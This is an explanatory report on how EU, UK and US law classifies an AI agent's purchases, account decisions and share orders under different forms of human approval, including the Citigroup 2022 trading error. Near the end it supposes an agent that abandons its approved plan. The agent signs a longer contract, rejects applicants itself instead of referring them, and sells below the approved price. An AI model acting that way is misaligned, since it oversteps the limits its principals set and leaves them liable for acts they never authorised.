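### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Its draft replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when such decisions are allowed. Under the draft, automation could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The investment firm could argue that it needs automated decisions to open accounts, even though an employee could have read the 20 applications.

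National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were reluctant to accept the change. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reported in March 2026 that a first compromise draft had dropped it. A narrower version returned in April. In the Council's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the presidency kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions, but clarified in a recital that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if the decision could be taken another way. The Council's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026) also keeps the provision worded as a right, and keeps the right to obtain human intervention.

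EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but it is not law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). At that point the European Parliament had no position of its own and faced more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Negotiations can't start until Parliament has a position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). In June, MLex reported that Parliament's joint draft largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text (*Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

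The Commission's draft and the May compromise both keep the word "solely", so neither would change what counts as human review, but both would make it easier to justify having none. Firms might then be less tempted to appoint a reviewer in name only, since a firm with a lawful way to automate gains less from a token approval. However, more applicants would get human review only if they asked for it.

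### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The new articles come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and took effect in February 2026. Under them, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act thus puts into statute a standard that the EU regulators had developed in guidance.

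The Act does not fully define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far profiling produced the decision. The more a decision rests on a risk score, the more a reviewer presumably has to do for their involvement to be meaningful. Ministers can also specify by regulation that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count. They could use this power to clarify the test or to let weak forms of review pass.

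In its 2026 draft guidance, the ICO expects much the same of reviewers as the Working Party does. The rules that apply once a decision counts as automated have changed more. A UK firm can now rely on most of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds for a significant automated decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data. The firm must inform the applicant about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

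A UK investment firm that admits its agent decides alone may therefore face only modest extra duties, mainly to provide notices and a working appeals process. For many firms, meeting those duties would cost less than reviewing every file properly. It also carries less legal risk than doing those reviews badly.

### California's three requirements

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, which the state's privacy agency finalised in 2025, describe the reviewer's work in more detail. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

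Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If the reviewer does not meet all three conditions, the business generally has to give notice before using the technology, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. One exception covers businesses that let people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

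The second requirement concerns what the reviewer does, so an experienced manager with full authority who never opens the file fails it despite meeting the other two. The requirement makes California's test harder to satisfy with a job title or a training certificate, although the rules set no minimum time for the analysis.

California's test is narrower than the one in SCHUFA in another way. An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor, but the agency removed that language. A decision can now fall outside the rules if the reviewer understands the score, examines the other information and then gives the score decisive weight. In the EU, the same reliance could make the score itself an automated decision.

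California's rules might not apply to the small investment firm at all. They cover only businesses above certain thresholds and exempt data covered by a federal financial privacy law. Their list of financial services includes loans and deposit accounts but not share dealing. The rules would more clearly apply to a large landlord or employer using a similar agent.

### Four minutes, or no applications at all

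One person at the firm approves the agent's recommendations on 20 applications in four minutes, an average of 12 seconds each. Another wrote the acceptance criteria last month and has never seen an application. The table assumes that each law applies to the firm and that the effects are serious enough to be covered.

| Test | Approved 20 applications in four minutes | Wrote the criteria but saw no application |
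|---|---|---|
| Article 22, as the Article 29 Working Party reads it | Probably automated, unless 12 seconds was enough to consider the relevant data | Automated |
| SCHUFA | The score is the decision if the reviewer draws strongly on it | The score is the decision if acceptance depends on it |
| UK Act | Probably automated, especially if profiling did most of the work | Automated if the software evaluates applicants; possibly human if it only applies a fixed rule |
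| California | Probably automated, because 12 seconds leaves little room for analysis | Automated, because nobody reviewed the output |

An average of 12 seconds per decision could mean that the reviewer spent five seconds on each of 19 straightforward acceptances and almost two and a half minutes on one doubtful refusal. The legal test applies to each decision separately, so the refusal might count as a human decision even if the acceptances don't. The 19 accepted applicants have little to complain about. If all 20 decisions were refusals based on a complex risk score, 12 seconds each would be very hard to defend.

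The person who wrote the criteria probably had more influence than the person who clicked. They may have decided what income an applicant needs and which documents the firm accepts. But they didn't look at any applicant's data, so they can't have noticed that a particular applicant's income was missing from the credit report. The right belongs to that applicant, who is helped little by someone's careful thought about applicants in general.

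European and UK guidance may differ on whether applying a fixed rule counts as an automated decision. The Working Party treats a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence as automated, even though people set the speed limit and the fine. The ICO treats the refusal of a type of card in its payment-card example as a human decision. The examples aren't quite parallel, since a fine targets an identified person and refusing a type of card usually has minor effects. Still, a firm that applies a fixed age limit has a better argument in the UK than in the EU that a human made the decision.

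### Evidence of a real review

A log of clicks is weaker evidence than a record of which documents the employee opened, how long each file was on screen, and whether their notes mention anything missing from the agent's summary. A reason such as "called the applicant, who sent a corrected payslip" is hard to write without doing some work. Uber's lack of personal contact with the drivers counted against the company for similar reasons, though many sound reviews won't need a phone call.

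The Article 29 Working Party recommends that an organisation record how much humans are involved in a decision, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment, a study of risks to the people whose data it uses. This record is useful, but it describes what the organisation planned and doesn't show what employees did in practice.

The rate at which reviewers overturn the agent is useful mainly when measured over many cases. Suppose the agent is wrong about 2% of applicants. A perfect reviewer would overturn nothing in about two out of three batches of 20, because 0.98 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.67. Over 1,000 applications, the same reviewer would overturn about 20, so a record with no changes would be strong evidence that something was wrong. The firm rarely knows the agent's true error rate, so it would need an independent re-examination of a sample of files. It could also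 add a few deliberately faulty recommendations to the queue and see whether the reviewer stops them.

A policy that allows employees to overrule the agent is weaker evidence of their authority if managers question everyone who does so. Emails, targets and staffing plans could show better than the policy whether employees can overrule the agent in practice. For example, a schedule that allows four minutes for 20 complex files is evidence against the firm.

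The firm holds almost all of this material, while an applicant usually sees only a letter. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision, but a firm can reply that this right doesn't apply because a human decided. The applicant then has to challenge the review without the records that would show whether it was real. A regulator can demand those records, and the GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply.

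### Vague, and expensive to enforce

One objection to all these tests is that "meaningful" and "strongly" are matters of degree, so firms can't be sure that they comply, and people can't enforce their rights without a long dispute. The difficulty of obtaining evidence supports this objection. In the Uber litigation, for example, the drivers lost in one court before winning in another, and then had to return to court because Uber had not fully complied. ADCU, the drivers' union, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that the district court found that Uber had failed to give two drivers the required information. Someone refused a share-dealing account is unlikely to litigate for that long.

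A precise rule would be easier to apply, but also easier to satisfy without reviewing anything. If the law required 60 seconds per application, a firm could disable the button for a minute, and the employee could wait without reading the application. Under a vague standard, a court could still ask what the employee did during that minute. California's list seems a reasonable compromise, since it names the work that a reviewer must do without reducing it to a number. Regulators could make any of the tests easier to enforce by requiring firms to keep the records described above and inspecting a sample.

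A firm's review costs also depend on whether it must review every decision. Where the law permits automation with safeguards, the investment firm could tell applicants that its agent makes the decisions and offer a human review to anyone who contests the result. If one of the 20 applicants contested it, the employee could spend all four minutes on that person's file.

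## When do financial rules say that trading is algorithmic, and what follows?

The investment firm's remaining 30 actions that afternoon are share orders. Like a mistaken software purchase, a mistaken order can cost the firm money, but a large enough order also moves the price for everyone else who trades that share. Regulators therefore supervise how firms produce their orders, even when no customer has complained. In the EU, the main rules are in MiFID II, a 2014 directive on investment firms and trading venues. Some of its strictest duties apply only to firms that engage in "algorithmic trading".

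### One automated parameter is enough

Under article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II, trading is algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically determines "individual parameters of orders" with "limited or no human intervention". The parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. A parameter is a smaller unit than those used in contract and data protection law, because a single order contains several parameters.

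The definition excludes systems that a firm uses only to route orders to trading venues, to process orders without determining any trading parameter, to confirm orders, or to handle trades after execution. If an employee types in an order and software only forwards it to the exchange, the firm isn't trading algorithmically. The EU's securities markets regulator, ESMA (2026), distinguishes simple routers from "smart" ones in its supervisory briefing. A router that also decides how to split the order, for example, falls within the definition.

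The directive doesn't define "limited" human intervention, but Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017) provides a test. Human intervention counts as limited or absent if software uses preset parameters to make decisions at any of four stages of an order (initiation, generation, routing or execution). Suppose the firm's manager chooses the share, the quantity and the highest acceptable price, then hands the order to a program that decides when to send each part of it. The trading is still algorithmic because the program chose the timing, even though the manager made every investment decision.

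### A click on every order

Suppose the agent chooses the price and timing of all 30 orders, but an employee must confirm each one before it leaves the firm. The firm could argue that this is substantial human intervention because the employee can stop any order.

ESMA treats trading as algorithmic even when a trader must authorise orders before they are submitted. It accepts that many firms require this authorisation, but says that an algorithm has still determined the orders' parameters. On its reading, a firm falls outside the definition only if a person intervenes in determining every parameter. The law firm CMS draws the same conclusion in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

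This reading makes the word "limited" almost redundant, because one automated parameter is enough however closely a person examines the order. But article 18 supports ESMA's reading, because it refers to automated decisions at "any" stage. The purpose of the rules supports it too, since an order with an absurd price disturbs the market just as much if someone clicked to approve it first.

The briefing is not binding, so a court could still give "limited" more weight. In the UK, the *algorithmic trading* entry in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) Handbook keeps the EU wording but lists the algorithm's role and the limited human intervention as two separate conditions. That layout makes it slightly easier for a UK firm to argue that the second condition is not met when a trader carefully checks each order.

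An algorithm that only alerts a trader to an investment opportunity is outside the definition, as long as no algorithm then executes the trade. The table shows how ESMA's reading applies to five ways the firm could place an order.

| How the order reaches the exchange | Algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|
| The agent sets the price and timing, and the employee clicks "confirm" | Yes |
| The employee sets everything, and a program sends the order in slices through the afternoon | Yes |
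| The agent reports that a share looks cheap, and the employee decides on an order and types it in | No |
| The agent recommends a share, price and quantity, and the employee types in the same figures | Unclear |
| The employee decides on an order and types it in, and software forwards it | No |

The fourth case most resembles the empty approval button that the firm might add to its account decisions. The numbers come from the agent, so a supervisor could reasonably say that the algorithm determined them, even though the employee appears to determine every parameter by typing it in. An employee could easily retype 30 orders in an afternoon, but a firm with thousands of orders a day couldn't avoid the rules this way.

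### The American proposal to exclude typed orders

In 2015, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures markets, proposed rules called Regulation AT, for "automated trading". Its definition of algorithmic trading was also broad, covering orders for which a computer determined details such as the product, price, quantity or timing. But it expressly excluded orders if a person had manually entered every parameter and no computer had any further discretion before submission.

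This definition would also have covered the trader who only confirms the algorithm's orders, because that trader doesn't enter a price. It apparently wouldn't have covered a trader who copied the algorithm's figures by hand, because the exclusion depended on who typed the parameters. That is easier to check than who chose them, but the test is also easier to satisfy without thinking.

Regulation AT never took effect. The strongest opposition concerned the source code of trading programs. The first version would have let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect the code without a subpoena, and trading firms objected that it was among their most valuable secrets. A revised version in 2016 added some protection but didn't end the dispute. Firms also opposed a new registration requirement and the amount of detail in the rules. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and instead adopted three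 broad principles that require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic trading. The exclusion for typed orders was not the main reason the proposal failed, so the failure gives little evidence of how well the exclusion would have worked.

### High-frequency trading and the individual order

MiFID II defines a high-frequency technique, a faster type of algorithmic trading, partly by the absence of human intervention in individual orders. Article 4(1)(40) requires three features: infrastructure designed to minimise delay, such as computers placed beside the exchange's own; a system that initiates, generates, routes or executes orders without human intervention "for individual trades or orders"; and a high rate of messages to the venue.

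A click on each order could therefore matter here, because if a person really had to approve every order at every stage, the firm could argue that the second feature was missing. However, the speed requirement makes this argument almost irrelevant. The European Commission set the threshold at an average of two messages per second for a single financial instrument, or four per second across all the instruments on a venue. Messages include new orders, changes and cancellations. An employee approving messages at the lower rate would have half a second for each, whereas the investment firm's agent sends one order every eight minutes.

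A firm that uses a high-frequency technique must keep time-sequenced records of all its orders, including cancelled ones. RTS 6, the technical standards described below, requires the firm to keep these records for five years. These duties add to those that apply to algorithmic trading in general.

### What the label brings

Article 17 of MiFID II requires a firm that trades algorithmically to notify its national regulator and the regulator of the trading venue. The firm must also have controls that prevent erroneous orders and keep its systems from contributing to a disorderly market. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, sets out these controls in detail.

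Before using a trading algorithm, the firm must test it in an environment separate from its live systems. The tests must check that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and still works under market stress. A person designated by senior management must authorise its use. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of venues it uses.

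Most of the testing rules apply only to algorithms that lead to order execution. *RTS 6 Sept 2015* (2015), an earlier draft of the standards, suggests which algorithms were meant to be exempt. It would have excused only those that make investment decisions and leave people to execute the orders by non-automated means. A firm whose employee reads the agent's advice and then types in the orders might therefore be exempt from most of the testing rules.

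Once trading starts, software must check every order against price limits and against maximum values and volumes. Another control counts how many times the firm has applied a strategy and, after a set number, disables the system until a designated employee turns it back on. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor the trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of a relevant event. As an emergency measure, the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. RTS 6 calls this "kill functionality".

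Every year, the firm must assess its algorithms and controls and produce a validation report, which senior management approves. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. The firm must also review material changes before it makes them. ESMA lists the retraining of a machine-learning component as a change that should lead a firm to consider new tests, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

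RTS 6 thus requires people to approve the algorithm, set its limits, watch its behaviour and stop it if necessary, but it doesn't require them to approve each order. This is mainly per-policy review, combined with supervision during the session.

The main exception is for orders that the software has blocked. If the firm still wants to send one, its risk management function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. RTS 6 allows this only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. A person therefore examines an individual order when something about it is unusual, and someone other than the trader must take part.

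### Hard blocks and soft blocks

ESMA distinguishes two kinds of block that should apply the limits. A hard block stops any order beyond a set value, volume or price, and a trader must not be able to override it, even with a colleague's consent. The firm can change the limit only after a thorough review involving its risk and compliance staff. A hard block is therefore a hard limit as defined earlier.

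A soft block is a warning at a threshold lower than a hard block's. The trader may override it, but ESMA recommends that overriding require some active input, such as re-entering the order's details. RTS 6 requires hard blocks, while ESMA only strongly recommends soft ones.

The limits also have to cover orders that software splits up. Suppose the firm caps each order at €100,000, and its agent splits a mistaken €3 million order into 30 equal parts, each just within the cap. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the original order as well as its parts, and to check the running total as the parts go out.

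### Is it worth avoiding the label?

A firm that stayed outside the definition would avoid the notification, the formal testing and the yearly validation report, but it would still need some controls. ESMA expects firms that trade without algorithms to have limits against erroneous orders too, under MiFID II's general rules on organisation and risk, and describes the full RTS 6 controls as best practice for them.

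The rules are also difficult to avoid in practice, since ESMA says that professional trading without computer algorithms is now an exception. A drawback of such a broad definition is that a small firm with 30 orders a day falls under the same regulation as a large high-speed trader. RTS 6 softens this by adjusting several duties to the nature, scale and complexity of the business. The small firm can run a simpler set of tests, but it can't replace them by having an employee click to approve orders.

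An investment firm remains fully responsible for software that it procures, including an agent bought from a technology company. ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend the trading without the supplier's consent. If one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA treats the executing firm as engaging in algorithmic trading, but CMS finds it unclear how that would work in practice.

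### Citigroup's US$444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker-dealer wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth US$58 million. The order form had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of units. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than US$7,000, so the system created a basket of 349 share orders totalling US$444 billion.

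The trader did check the size before going on. But a data feed was down, so the system used a price of minus one instead of the real price, and the field the trader checked showed minus 58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total. The trader was expecting the number 58 million, so they clicked "Execute".

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking supervisor, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the other 646 were soft. The trader could dismiss all the soft warnings with a single click, and did so without scrolling through the list. The soft warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom, and it gave no figure because of the missing data.

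A final confirmation screen then showed that the remaining orders were worth about US$196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader clicked "OK", and the orders went to an algorithm that would carry out the sales in slices over the rest of the day.

The FCA's figures show what happened to the 349 orders:

| Outcome | Orders | Value still unsold (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped them | 58 | 248 billion |
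| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | 7 billion |
| Controls suspended them after selling had begun | 242 | 163 billion |
| No control suspended them before the trader cancelled | 42 | 24.6 billion |

The algorithm sold shares worth US$1.4 billion before the trader cancelled everything, about 14 minutes after the orders began to execute. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost US$48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

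The human monitors didn't help. The usual monitoring desk was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. That team was phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. A second monitoring team's software filtered out most of the relevant alerts, and the team's email arrived 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader discovered the mistake on a different screen, which showed the trading desk's overall risk.

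### Clicks, limits and the size of the mistake

The trader's three clicks stopped none of the orders, while automatic controls stopped or suspended most of them. Citigroup is a striking example of failed confirmation screens, but it is a single case, which regulators investigated because the screens failed. Nobody has a comparable record of the mistakes that traders noticed in a pop-up and corrected.

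The pop-up was also a poor test of human attention. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes an earlier incident at the same desk, in November 2020, when a trader closed a similar warning and said traders often received it because of data and price-limit problems. That year, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that managers in the region weren't monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks. The FCA says good warnings let traders pause and reflect, but it criticised this one for combining every kind of alert in one list and letting traders proceed without reading it.

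The hard blocks had serious faults too. The limit for a single order was US$2 billion, over 30 times the value of the whole basket the trader meant to sell. There was no hard limit on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled every order before it reached the trading algorithm. Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup added a hard basket limit of US$4 billion and cut the single-order limit to US$250 million.

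Even the new basket limit would catch only very large errors. If the trader had entered US$580 million instead of US$58 million, the basket would have been well below US$4 billion. The error would have triggered the soft warning at US$100 million, and the outcome would have depended on whether the trader read it. A lower hard limit would catch more errors but also block more of the large trades the desk intends to make.

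The incident also shows how broad the legal definition is. A person started the trade, entered its details and confirmed it more than once, but both regulators still found breaches of their algorithmic trading rules. Those rules required effective limits and monitoring, which Citigroup lacked, and further confirmations from the trader would not have fixed that.

### Artificial intelligence in trading

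Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions artificial intelligence, but ESMA applies the existing duties to it and asks national regulators to check how firms deal with AI in their yearly assessments. Firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. They should also consider AI when setting their limits, because some market participants now use advanced models, including generative AI, to produce signals that conventional trading software then acts on, often without human intervention.

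ESMA notes that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, though the list of such uses is reviewed every year. The Act's human oversight requirements for high-risk systems therefore don't add a check of each order. ESMA has said it may update its briefing as the technology develops. The FCA has taken a similar approach to AI in general, and said in 2025 that it planned to rely on its existing rules rather than write extra ones.

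Some of these rules fit an agent built on a language model badly. Article 18 refers to decisions made "according to pre-determined parameters", which describes a program with fixed rules better than an agent that works out its own approach. A firm would have a weak argument that this wording puts its agent outside the definition, because the main definition contains no such condition and ESMA's examples include strategies that rely on machine learning. A bigger problem may be explaining the agent's decisions when the firm rents the model and can't examine how it works. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the firm may also miss a change that should lead to new tests.

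### Where the comparison with other agents fails

Trading controls rely on each share order having a price and a quantity, which software can compare with limits in a fraction of a second. Many other actions, such as sending a letter that rejects an account applicant, have no such numbers to check. The firm could cap how many rejections its agent sends in an hour, but the cap wouldn't reveal that one of them was based on another person's fraud conviction.

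Trading algorithms are also easier to test than general-purpose agents. ESMA describes algorithms as specific to a context and says they must be testable and controllable. A firm can test a trading algorithm in simulated markets and count the erroneous orders. A general-purpose agent that browses the web, writes messages and changes files can face far more kinds of situations, and people may disagree about which of its actions were errors.

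Some actions also have no useful equivalent of cancelling all orders. An order may wait on the exchange before anyone accepts it, and an algorithm that sells in slices leaves most of a large order unsold for hours. Citigroup's trader could therefore still cancel most of the basket after 14 minutes. But when an agent sends an email or deletes a file, there may be nothing left to cancel one second later. Controls on such actions have to work before the agent acts.

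Finally, share trading takes place among licensed firms on supervised venues, many of which can halt trading when prices move sharply. If an investment firm's limits fail, the venue may still contain some of the damage. But when the firm's agent wrongly rejects an applicant, usually no other institution can stop the rejection letter.

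## How do these laws classify one agent under different kinds of approval?

The table classifies the investment firm's agent under each of the four approval arrangements. It applies the US statutes to purchases, the EU and UK versions of the GDPR to account applications, and MiFID II to share orders. The classifications are for an agent that chooses what to buy, evaluates applicants who would be seriously affected by a refusal, and sets the price or timing of each order. Some of the answers about share orders depend on ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is non-binding guidance for supervisors.

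"Certain" means that a statute or court ruling gives the answer. "Likely" means that the answer is based on regulators' guidance or on inference. "Open" means that there are good arguments on both sides.

| | A click for each action | Rules set in advance | One approval for the afternoon | Review by a second AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software purchases | Not automated on the firm's side. Likely. The contract is valid. | Automated. Certain under E-SIGN. The contract is valid. | Automated. Certain. The contract is valid. |
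| Account applications | Human if the employee really reviews each file, automated if not. The test is certain, but the result depends on evidence. A real review avoids the duties that come with automation. | Automated if the agent evaluates people. Likely. Open if it only applies a fixed rule. If automated, an EU firm needs a permitted ground, and EU and UK firms must offer safeguards. | Automated. Likely, because the employee approves before seeing any file. Same duties. | Automated. Certain. Same duties. |
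| Share orders | Algorithmic. Likely, on ESMA's reading. The firm must notify regulators, test, set limits and monitor. | Algorithmic. Certain. Same duties, though the rules can supply some of the required limits. | Algorithmic. Likely, unless the employee has fixed every detail of every order. Same duties. | Algorithmic. Certain. Same duties, and the second model may need testing too. |

### One click, three results

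A click before each action has a different effect in each row. For a purchase, it probably means the agent no longer counts as an "electronic agent" under E-SIGN, even if the employee barely looks at the screen. E-SIGN's definition, which Baker McKenzie considers broad enough for modern AI agents, requires that there be no "review or action by an individual" at the time. An employee who clicks without reading hasn't reviewed the purchase but has arguably taken an action. This argument depends on the word "action", and a court could decide that a click alone isn't enough.

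A person's click to approve an application changes how the law classifies the decision only if the person actually reviews the application. In an example from the ICO's draft guidance, a clocking-in system flags a worker's lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. This counts as a human decision even though software flagged the lateness. The ICO also studied automated recruitment with more than 30 employers. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, many of them said their tools supported human decisions, but the regulator found that there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice.

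On ESMA's reading, a share order is still algorithmic after an employee clicks to approve it, because the algorithm has already set the price or the timing. So if an employee clicks 60 times in an afternoon without reading anything, the ten purchases probably become human acts, while the 20 application decisions stay automated and the 30 orders stay algorithmic. The clicks change only how the purchases are classified, which has the fewest consequences because the contracts are valid either way.

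Clicking to confirm can still matter in a dispute over a mistaken purchase. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) says that customers who have a chance to correct an error before a purchase is final, and don't take it, have arguably ratified the transaction, or adopted it as their own. The Future of Privacy Forum says UETA's right to undo mistakes gives companies that offer purchasing agents a reason to show confirmation prompts.

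Both commentaries treat this as a right people have when an AI agent buys for them. But UETA's rule covers only errors made in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so whether they have that right may depend on whose agent it is. A shopper who types the wrong quantity into a technology company's shopping assistant can argue that the assistant is the company's agent. The investment firm has a weaker argument, because it configured its agent and gave it access to the firm's accounts.

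### Why rules approved in advance rarely count

Under nearly every test, a manager who approves rules before a session hasn't reviewed the acts that follow. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* applies UETA's "ordinary course" test to AI agents. Under that test, an agent with good standing rules more clearly counts as automated, because such rules are meant to let routine purchases through without review. In data protection law, the ICO reasons that people design a system long before it makes any decision about a person, so their work can't directly alter a specific outcome.

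The main exception is a fixed rule about applicants. The ICO's payment-card example suggests that such a rule can be a human decision, but this fits the ICO's view of system design only if the test is how much the rule leaves for the software to judge. A ban on applicants under 18 leaves almost nothing to judge if the software compares a typed date of birth with today's date. It leaves more if a language model has to read the date from a photographed passport, because the model could misread it and reject a 30-year-old whom no human decided to reject.

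This distinction is an inference from the ICO's examples, and the guidance may still change. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO is also collecting evidence on AI agents, with automated decisions as one of six themes. The responses will inform a statutory code of practice, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). EU firms have less reason to rely on the exception because the UK is more permissive than the EU on automated decisions, according to Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI*.

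### Review by a second AI model

Adding a second AI model to review an agent's actions does not change how these laws classify the agent, because they refer to review by an "individual", a "human" or, in the United Nations convention, a "natural person", the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company. Ohio's version of UETA, in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, has separate rules for contracts between two electronic agents and contracts between an electronic agent and an individual. A model that reads a proposed purchase and returns "allow" or "block" is a program that responds to electronic records without human review, so it also fits the definition of an electronic agent.

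None of the tests sets a level of accuracy at which software would count as a person. Suppose the second model catches 19 of every 20 wrongful rejections and a conscientious employee catches 12. Only the employee's review can make the decisions count as human. This distinction is hard to justify as a way to reduce errors, but Article 22 also protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision, as Thomas Helbing explains, and greater accuracy doesn't provide that protection. An applicant with an unusual history may want a person who can listen to an explanation and take responsibility for the result.

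The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, accepts AI monitors in addition to human ones. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) suggests that agents could monitor other agents so that a human operator can take over when something looks wrong. For automated processes that greatly affect people's rights, it suggests a double check by "different people".

A second model can therefore help the firm manage risk, which the GDPR also requires, but it does not replace the human reviewer. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) distinguishes two roles for human review in UK law: it determines whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a separate compliance task. A firm that lets two models decide accepts that the decision is solely automated, but it still needs a person to review the case if a rejected applicant asks for human intervention.

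The second model may also refer some cases to the employee. If it refers two of the 20 applications and the employee reviews both properly, those two are probably human decisions and the other 18 are automated. The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks because they leave some decisions with no human check. The same objection applies to the 18, even if the firm argues, perhaps correctly, that referral is better than random sampling because the model picks out the doubtful cases.

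In trading, a second model could even add to the firm's duties. The legal definition of algorithmic trading includes whether to place an order among the parameters an algorithm may determine, and a model that can hold an order back arguably determines this. It would then be a trading algorithm that needs its own tests. The firm could argue that the model is a risk control and doesn't trade. Either way, ESMA considers it good practice to think about new tests when a firm changes its risk controls.

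### Twelve tool calls and one question

Suppose the agent buys ten software licences in twelve tool calls. It searches for sellers, opens a product page, creates an account, picks a plan, sets the quantity, accepts the seller's terms, enters the billing address, turns on automatic renewal, enters the card number, submits the order, downloads the licence keys and files the receipt. It asks the employee about only one of these steps.

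If the agent asks only whether it may use the company card, the employee has approved a way to pay and may know nothing about the price or the renewal. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, notes that authorising a payment doesn't by itself show that the buyer agreed to the contract's terms. It is much more useful for the agent to ask just before it submits the order, if the screen shows the seller, price, quantity and renewal.

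Even then, the purchase might not count as fully human. Both US statutes cover programs that act "in whole or in part" without review. Nobody reviewed the agent's acceptance of the seller's terms, so a court could still classify it as an electronic agent for that part of the purchase. This is an inference, because neither definition specifies whether to examine each tool call or the purchase as a whole.

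The answer has little effect on whether a contract exists, and a dispute is more likely to be about its terms. In one of Patel's examples, a household's shopping agent buys a suitable replacement under terms that turn the purchase into a subscription. Courts have rarely struck down standard online terms, partly because buyers had a chance to read them. Patel argues that this defence is weaker when an agent checked out alone, though courts will still be reluctant to void standard terms wholesale. The argument would probably help a consumer more than an investment firm.

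Patel advises companies to choose one event as the act of agreement and design the system around it. The log should then distinguish what the user instructed, what the system inferred, what the seller presented and what the agent accepted. In the licence purchase, the natural event to choose is the moment before the agent submits the order.

Splitting a task into separate tool calls has a different effect under the other two bodies of law. If an agent makes twelve tool calls and then rejects an applicant, it has made one decision, so an employee who approved only its request for a credit report hasn't reviewed the rejection. Many tool calls involve no decision about a person. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that sends employees news summaries on subjects they have chosen. But Freshfields, in a commentary on the AEPD's guidance, notes that firms must also assess actions that affect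 people indirectly or through later processes. If an agent marks a customer's file "high risk" and another system later refuses the customer because of it, the mark may have been the decisive step.

A trading agent's activity is more certain to count as algorithmic trading if the agent splits large orders into smaller ones, because ESMA lists automated order slicing as a form of algorithmic trading.

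### A plan that the agent abandons

At one o'clock, the employee approves the agent's plan to renew ten licences with the current supplier for a year, pass doubtful applications to the employee, and sell 3,000 shares for at least €20 each. At three o'clock, the agent signs a three-year contract with a cheaper supplier, rejects four doubtful applicants itself, and sells some of the shares at €19.

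The licence purchase was automated under the plan and remains so. The firm now disputes whether the law attributes the contract to it, and E-SIGN leaves courts some latitude on that question. Patel asks whether the agent stayed within the range of decisions that the buyer delegated, and notes that wide discretion makes it harder to say that the buyer agreed to the exact transaction. In *Authorizing agentic payments*, Tang raises a similar question about who bears the loss when a payment exceeds the agent's authority, which users, banks, payment platforms and merchants can end up disputing.

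The approved plan is good evidence of what the firm authorised, but like an internal spending limit, it may not help the firm against a seller who never saw it. This is an inference from general principles that courts might not apply to software.

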